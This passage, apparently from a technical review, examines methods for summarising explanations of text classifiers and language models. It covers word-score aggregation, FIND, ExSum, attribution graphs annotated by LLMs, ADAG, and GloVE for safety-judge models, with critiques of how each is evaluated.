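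A developer can also start from one puzzling prediction and look up its nearest neighbours, the training comments with the most similar vectors. Ebert and colleagues examined 200 of the model's mistakes and found 28 that they couldn't understand from the text alone. One was the harmless comment "fine with me . ck", which the model classified as toxic. Its neighbours contained swear words that their writers had broken up with punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. For each puzzling comment, the researchers looked at five neighbours whose label matched the model's prediction. They found a likely reason for 22 of the 28 mistakes using highlights and 20 using PMI. They acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and that the difference may not be significant. Looking up neighbours seems useful, but this test gives little reason to base the search on highlights rather than PMI.

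The method misses word order, position and length, and Ebert and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only BERT, and only on tasks with two classes. The summaries can be no more faithful than the scores they combine. The method finds problems but doesn't fix them, although some have an obvious remedy, such as rebalancing the training data.

### Keywords that survive retraining

Some words get high scores only because of chance events in training. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, removed such words by training the same type of classifier 100 times. The classifier sorted web pages into eight genres, such as news-like narrative, how-to pages and song lyrics. Each time, they trained it on a different random two-thirds of 38,760 pages and used Integrated Gradients to explain its predictions on the rest.

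In each run, a program took the 20 top-scoring words from every correctly classified page and averaged their scores by genre. It then kept only words that were selected in more than 60% of the runs and occurred in more than five pages. The first keywords for interactive discussion were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". On average, 82 of a genre's top 100 keywords appeared in no other genre's list. The spoken genre got no keywords, probably because the classifiers recognised it poorly and varied widely from run to run. The empty list is useful, since an ordinary ranking would have produced 20 words that meant little.

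But a stable word isn't necessarily a good reason for a prediction. The keywords for narrative pages include "1867", which the program selected in 92% of the runs. All the runs drew on the same collection of pages, so a quirk of that collection can show up in all of them. The filter also removes quirks that occur in only a few runs, and the model a team uses may have some of these. The method is therefore better for learning about genres than for debugging one finished model. Using only correct predictions makes it even less useful for debugging, although Rönnqvist and colleagues point out that a team could apply the method to wrong ones instead.

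### Word clouds that people can switch off

A developer who finds a bad word in a list still has to work out how to change the model. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people act on the summary directly. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design that scans a text for short phrases. Just before its output, each network computed 30 numbers, called features, that responded to different phrases of two to four words. For each feature, a word cloud showed the phrases that produced the strongest response.

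Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the model used the feature, the program switched it off:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ holds the features, $W$ holds their weights for each class, and $b$ holds a constant for each class. $Q$ is a grid of ones with a column of zeros for every disabled feature, and $\odot$ multiplies $W$ and $Q$ entry by entry. The program then retrained only this last step.

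The clouds contain phrases, so they can show "not good" and "not bad" separately, which a list of single words can't do. They also describe what the model computes internally, so switching one off directly affects its predictions.

In one experiment, the networks sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Workers voted to switch off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to people's names. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false detections, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

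In another experiment, the networks classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. Their error rates differed between biographies of men and women. Disabling about 11 features reduced one measure of this difference from 0.250 to 0.163 and another from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure increased gender bias in networks that detected abusive messages. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and workers left them enabled because they were relevant to abuse. One person then disabled every feature with gendered phrases, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most measures of bias, but it also removed features that helped detect abuse, and F1 fell by 4% on the original data.

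Reading the clouds takes more effort as models grow. BERT has 768 features at the corresponding point. At 30 seconds per cloud, one person would need more than six hours to judge them all, and ten people voting on each would need 64 hours in total. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off larger parts of such a model instead. They also got less promising results with LSTMs, perhaps because the clouds didn't describe those features accurately.

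### A separate list for each type of utterance

Another way to preserve some context is to summarise each type of sentence separately. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that judges whether a customer-service user is a person or a chatbot. The method sorts parts of each message by dialogue act, meaning what the speaker is doing, such as stating how many adults are travelling. A program averages or otherwise combines the word scores within each act into a list in advance. When a new message arrives, the program looks up the lists for that message's acts and adds them together.

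The lists show patterns that depend on the situation. When chatbots state their travel needs, they tend to add questions such as "any recommendations?", while people are more likely to mention "my wife" or "friends". For both datasets and both classes, deleting the top words for the relevant acts changed the classifier's output more than deleting words from one general list did. This may be partly because a list chosen to suit a message shares more words with it.

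Yuan and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare the full report with a plain list of scores for four messages. People preferred the report in 69% of the 52 responses. But the report also explained the prediction in written sentences, so the preference may have had nothing to do with the lists. The survey didn't test whether people understood the classifier better. Producing the explanation took under a second, but the whole process, including finding the dialogue acts, took 2.2 seconds per message on one dataset and 4.7 on the other.

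### Do readers learn more from a summary?

A list of 20 words takes less time to read than 2,500 highlighted reviews, but few experiments have tested what people learn from such a list. The best evidence comes from Arora and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, in which people edited reviews to make a model less confident. This table gives the full results for BERT, with about 25 people in each group.

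| Explanation during practice | Predictions reversed on new reviews | Fall in confidence on new reviews | Model's predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 points | 57.1% |
| LIME highlights | 7.7% | 6.1 points | 56.4% |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 13.6% | 10.4 points | 56.6% |
| Highlights from an imitation model | 21.3% | 14.9 points | 60.5% |
| The same highlights and a general word list | 31.6% | 23.6 points | 55.7% |

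Only the group with the general list did clearly better than the group without explanations. The list gave 20 words for each class, and about one in five of the group's edits used one of them. But the group was no better at guessing what the model would predict. They had learned some words that shift the model's predictions, but not how it reaches a prediction from a whole review.

The list came from the imitation model, a linear model that agreed with BERT on 88% of about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a general word list can help people. But because the list wasn't made by averaging highlights, the experiment can't show whether any of the ranking formulas above would produce one that works as well.

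Other kinds of summary can be hard to use. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) tested models on sentence pairs built from 194 templates, such as "X, but not Y, is a doctor" followed by "Y is a doctor". In a pilot study, four computer science students saw summaries of a model's accuracy and predicted which of five ranges its accuracy on other templates would fall into. Their predictions were close to random, and more detailed summaries hardly helped. The researchers concluded that accuracy figures for each template put a large cognitive load on readers, though they didn't measure that load with a questionnaire or a second task.

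The summaries also hid a lot of variation. On the template about professions, BERT got 0% right for engineers and 92% for professors when the names were male. An average for the template describes neither case, so students who understood that average perfectly would still have made bad predictions.

In the next pilot, people saw explained examples for each question. They averaged 14.5 correct answers out of 25 when Tarunesh and colleagues chose examples from useful templates, and 17 when a program picked the most similar sentence pairs. The average rose to 22 when the questions were also changed to ask about specific sentences instead of accuracy ranges. Because the questions changed along with the explanations, only the difference between 14.5 and 17 is much evidence about the explanations, and the pilots were very small.

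Summaries may be easier to remember for people who use a system repeatedly. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) studied a program that recommends research papers. Of 30 participants, nine said they forgot or rarely used the explanations of single recommendations, while one said the same of the general explanation. People who had both were the most confident about explaining how they wanted the system to change. Two participants found the single explanations useful for understanding papers they hadn't expected.

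People deciding single cases did better with explanations of those cases. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed 242 people's decisions about loans and job applicants, which used tabular data rather than text. Some participants saw scores for the features of the case, and others saw rules or a description of the model's general behaviour. When the model was right but not confident, the scores raised people's accuracy from about 49% to 59%, according to the fitted statistical model.

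When the model was wrong and not confident, scores made people who enjoy demanding thinking more likely to copy its mistake, and other people less likely to. This finding comes from only 133 decisions, and the percentages in the paper's text don't match those implied by its regression table, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These studies suggest that a loan officer should see an explanation for the loan application under review, while a developer should start with a summary and use single cases to investigate it. None of the studies compared the faults developers found when given equal time with a summary and with individual highlights, which is the comparison a team with limited time would most want.

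### Checking a summary on held-out texts

A summary will usually fit the texts it came from, so a team should set some texts aside before making it. It can build the word list or clusters from half of the collection and test them on the other half. The team also needs to turn each finding into a testable rule, such as "'boring' gets a negative score".

*ExSum* (2022) proposes three measures for such rules. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to. Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall within the range the rule predicts. Sharpness is the chance that a randomly chosen score would fall outside that range, so a narrower range is sharper.

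Sharpness is necessary because a vague rule is easy to satisfy. One rule in the paper predicts scores between −0.01 and 1.0, and 90.4% of the relevant scores fall in that range. But its sharpness is only 28.6%, which means about 71% of all scores fall in that range anyway, so the rule is much less informative than it would seem from its 90.4% validity alone.

The extended toy model shows the trade-off. "Not" has a Shapley value of −2.0 in "not good" and +1.25 in "not bad". The rule "'not' is negative" is right in one of the two texts. A predicted range of −2.0 to +1.25 is right in both but gives the reader almost no information. With separate rules for "not" before a positive word and before a negative word, each prediction can be right and narrow. The reader then has two rules to remember, and a real model may need hundreds.

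With 200 held-out occurrences of a word, a validity of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The team should also repeat the clustering with a different number of clusters and different random starting points, and discard any cluster that doesn't reappear.

These checks compare one set of scores with another, so a summary can pass them even if all the scores are unfaithful. The team therefore also needs to edit held-out texts, as in the review protocol, using control words that are equally common and similar in meaning. If the listed words don't change the model's output more than the controls do, the list isn't a good guide to what affects it.

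Finally, the team can test whether the summary helps its readers. One group studies the summary for 20 minutes, and another spends the same time on randomly chosen highlighted texts. Both groups then predict how particular edits to held-out texts will change the model's output. With 20 people per group and 30 questions each, a group score of 60% has a margin of error of at least four points. Some edits should involve words listed in the summary in contexts where they have no effect. Otherwise, people could get every answer right by assuming those words always matter.

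## Having a language model read the explanations

A developer with no time to read thousands of explanations could give them to a language model and read its summary instead. This would save the most time with attribution graphs, which extend word scores to the inside of a model and take a person hours to understand.

### From word scores to a graph

A word score connects an input word directly to the output, while an attribution graph fills in the steps between them. It covers one prompt and one prediction. Its main units are features inside the model, such as a pattern of activity that appears when a text is about Texas. A program builds the graph in four steps:

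1. It replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders. These are networks trained to imitate the blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's paper on the method, calls the result a replacement model.
2. It runs the prompt and freezes attention and other non-linear steps at their current values, so that each quantity becomes a sum of contributions from earlier ones.
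3. It makes a node for each input token, active feature and likely output token. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.
4. It calculates the strength of each connection and removes the weak ones.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of the connection from node $s$ to node $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it feeds the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates $w_{s \to t}$ from gradients, so each connection is in effect a gradient-times-input score between two nodes.

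Suppose the toy model has an internal feature, "negated praise", that equals 1 when "not" and "good" are both present. For "not good", the graph's direct connections to the output are −0.5 from "not", +2 from "good" and −3 from the feature. If each word gets half the credit for the feature, the paths from "good" add up to 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and those from "not" add up to −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0. These are the words' Shapley values, but the graph also shows that "good" is positive in itself and that a separate step reverses its effect.

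Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when its model Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". The word "Texas" isn't in the question, so no highlight could show this step. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools instead of the model. A graph can therefore be unfaithful to the model even before anyone summarises it.

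### Handing the graph to a model

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding one of these graphs took a person a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a short factual prompt typically produces 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The features have no names, so a researcher has to read texts that strongly activate each one, work out what those texts have in common, and group similar features. At two hours per graph, a thousand graphs would take one person a working year.

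Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for this. For each feature, the model receives five activating texts and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and writes a short description. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph cut down to 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

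The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the group's features.

| Source of the groups | Correct feature picked | Correct texts picked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
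| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it grouped the features by their written descriptions, while people also consider other things, such as a feature's place in the graph. In the second test, which uses the texts, the automatic groups were about as good as the human ones.

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of them, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the unstated state or country. It overlooked the relevant features in two of the others, and the graph for the third had none. But GPT-5 mini could have guessed the middle step, because it had also received the prompt and the predicted answer, and anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can fill in the state. Changing the groups' activity gave better evidence. Switching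 a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it.

The researchers also annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at five cents each. GPT-5.4 scored the graphs for signs of interesting behaviour, and the researchers reviewed ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model being explained predicted "Fork" after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Its features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water, and it then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Screening so many graphs by hand would have been impractical, but the researchers can't tell from this search how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 rejected.

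### Good scores for uninformative groups

Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would recover these paths. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds of the groups were named after things visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign.

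Yet on 20 of these graphs the groups scored 87% on picking features, where guessing gives 10%, and 70% on picking texts, where guessing gives 50%. A group named "plus sign" passes easily if its features respond to plus signs. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the tests measure whether a group is coherent and its label fits. A summary can meet both conditions without explaining how the model gets its answer.

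The summary also omits any features or neurons that the method doesn't put into a group. On the prompts about capitals, the method grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of the model's raw neurons. A reader who sees only the eight groups may forget about the rest.

### ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do in the graph instead of by written descriptions. For each neuron, it scores how much each input word contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. Both sets of scores use gradient times input, so the first set is a word highlight for the neuron.

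Let $a$ be the similarity of two neurons' word scores and $b$ the similarity of their output scores, with negative values set to zero. For each prompt, the similarity of the two neurons is

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The program averages this over the prompts and clusters the neurons. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but have different effects on the answer, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, their similarity is 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs under ordinary k-means. Someone still has to choose the number of clusters by hand.

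One language model then writes several descriptions of each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's scores from each description. The program keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight clusters that people had picked for the Dallas prompt, predictions from the model-written descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true word scores, compared with 0.78 for descriptions by a human expert. For output scores, the correlation was 0.81 for the model's descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. But the program had picked the best of 20 model-written descriptions by this same measure, which gives the model an advantage.

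Switching clusters off had mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and without the one labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas". These effects fit the labels. But for 22 of the 25 clusters reported for this prompt, the probability changed by less than three percentage points. Some descriptions are also garbled. The one for the Texas cluster gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

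In the larger Qwen3 32B, switching off a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" to 1%, although Sacramento has nothing to do with Dallas. Arora, Wu and colleagues describe it in their discussion as a broad cluster for capitals. It was one of the two most important clusters in the graph, but someone who read only its label would have dismissed it.

On addition, the labels seem more informative than those from GPT-5 mini. One cluster, labelled "sums near 42", is active mainly when the sum is about 40 or 140. But switching off or doubling any single cluster didn't change the model's top answer to 18 + 24. The clusters may be redundant, in which case removing one has little effect, just as deleting one of two identical ratings does. So the labels could be right, but this test doesn't confirm them.

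### Grouping features without written descriptions

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) object that language models both write and score ADAG's labels. They cite earlier research in which model-written descriptions of features failed when researchers intervened on those features.

Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules instead of using such descriptions. A language model writes four or five variations of the prompt. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" goes in the group "Texas", and one that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" goes in "Say (Austin)". A researcher can trace each assignment to a particular threshold.

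They tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state, city or capital and amplifying those for another, to see whether the model would give the other state's capital. Across 2,450 pairs of states, this worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. For the 72.8% figure, a pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. Success rates were 77.8% for book authors but only 18.9% for painters' first names.

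A person had annotated only the Dallas graph, so the comparison with human groups used Texas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points. The automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of them, and the human groups did so for 38. This is the best evidence that automatic grouping can match a person's, but it covers simple two-step facts in one small model. It also shows that the groups can be used to change the answer, but doesn't prove that the model normally uses them to reach it.

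### GloVE: merging a judge's reasons

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that act as judges, deciding for example whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. One such model judged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. The paper's method, GloVE, starts from explanations in words.

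A second language model proposes reasons for and against the verdict. LIME finds the words that influenced the judge, and another prompt checks whether those words support each reason. The reasons that pass form a rule. In this case, the rule is that the request is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

GloVE then merges many such rules. It takes a cluster of similar reasons and has a language model suggest labels for it. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each reason is to imply each label, and GloVE picks the label that the most reasons imply. For example, if the reasons are "cutting off heads", "stabbing" and "gun sales", and the suggested labels are "violence" and "knife attack", GloVE replaces the first two reasons with "violence", which both imply, and keeps "gun sales" separate. The new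 label keeps the old reasons' links to opposing considerations such as "culinary context". Several rounds produce a short list of general rules.

The check applies to each merger separately, so errors can build up. The paper proves a lower bound on how well the final labels follow from the original reasons, but the bound shrinks with every round. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the factor in the bound is 0.9 after one round and 0.59 after five.

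Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the rules matched the judge's verdicts on seven text datasets. The comparison method, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words.

| Judge | Agreement with GloVE's rules | Agreement with GELPE's rules | Collections where GloVE agreed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 71% to 98% | 22% to 71% | 6, with 1 tie |
| Llama Guard | 57% to 97% | 61% to 99% | 1, with 1 tie |

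GloVE was clearly better for one judge but not for the other. Some of the highest figures come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, so a rule that always predicts "harmful" would also do well on them. The paper's main text doesn't say whether the test texts were separate from those used to produce the rules, so these figures may overstate how well the rules predict verdicts on new texts.

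Leaving out the FactReasoner check usually lowered agreement. For Granite Guardian, agreement on one collection fell from 88% to 5%. But for Llama Guard, agreement rose on two collections, from 56% to 73% and from 57% to 69%. So the check is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee better rules.

In a user study, 18 people saw rules from one of the two methods and predicted the judge's verdicts on ten requests each. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, not a significant difference. The study had no group without rules, so it can't show whether either set helped. People rated GloVE's rules as more useful but struggled to understand them. The requests came from a collection on which GloVE's rules matched the judges' verdicts only 60% to 74% of the time, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many wrong predictions.

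### Checking what the model wrote

All of these methods save a person from reading the raw explanations, but the person then has to trust a fluent summary that may be wrong. Checking with a second language model helps only a little. Patel and colleagues repeated their tests with Gemini and Claude models and got similar rankings, so the results don't depend on GPT-5 mini scoring its own output higher. But all of these models have learned that Dallas is in Texas, and all may accept "Texas" as the middle step for that reason alone.

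A stricter check is the prediction test described earlier for word lists. A person or model that hasn't seen the explanations uses the summary to predict held-out outputs, and a control reader predicts the same outputs without it.

The team can also test the claimed cause by changing it, either by editing the text as in the review protocol or by switching off the features and, for comparison, an equal number of control features. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the label, and it showed that the misnamed Sacramento cluster was important.

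Finally, a person can read a random sample of the original explanations and compare it with the summary. The sample has to include some that the summarising model rejected or left ungrouped. If someone read 60 of the 990 graphs that the researchers didn't review and found nothing interesting, about 50 of the 990 could still be interesting, by the same arithmetic as for highlighted texts.

| Method | Predicting held-out outputs | Intervening on the claimed cause | Reading a sample |
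|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Not tested | Passed for capitals | Partial: people read the three failures and ten selected graphs |
| ADAG | Not tested; descriptions predicted internal scores instead | Mixed for capitals, no change of answer for addition | Partial: comparison with an expert on eight clusters |
| Birardi and Paulo | Not tested | Passed for capitals and books, weaker for products and paintings | Partial: comparison with one human-annotated graph |
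| GloVE | Mixed, and possibly not on held-out texts | Not tested | No systematic check of the rules against the original reasons |

Gajcin and colleagues describe their reasons as causally sufficient to change the verdict, but they only ask a language model whether the words LIME highlights support each reason. They also tested paraphrases and spelling changes, which show whether the rules still hold when the wording changes but not whether the stated reason caused the verdict. To test the rule about violence, they could replace the violent part of a request, keep everything else, and run the judge again. This takes one extra run per request, so a team could test every rule in the summary this way.
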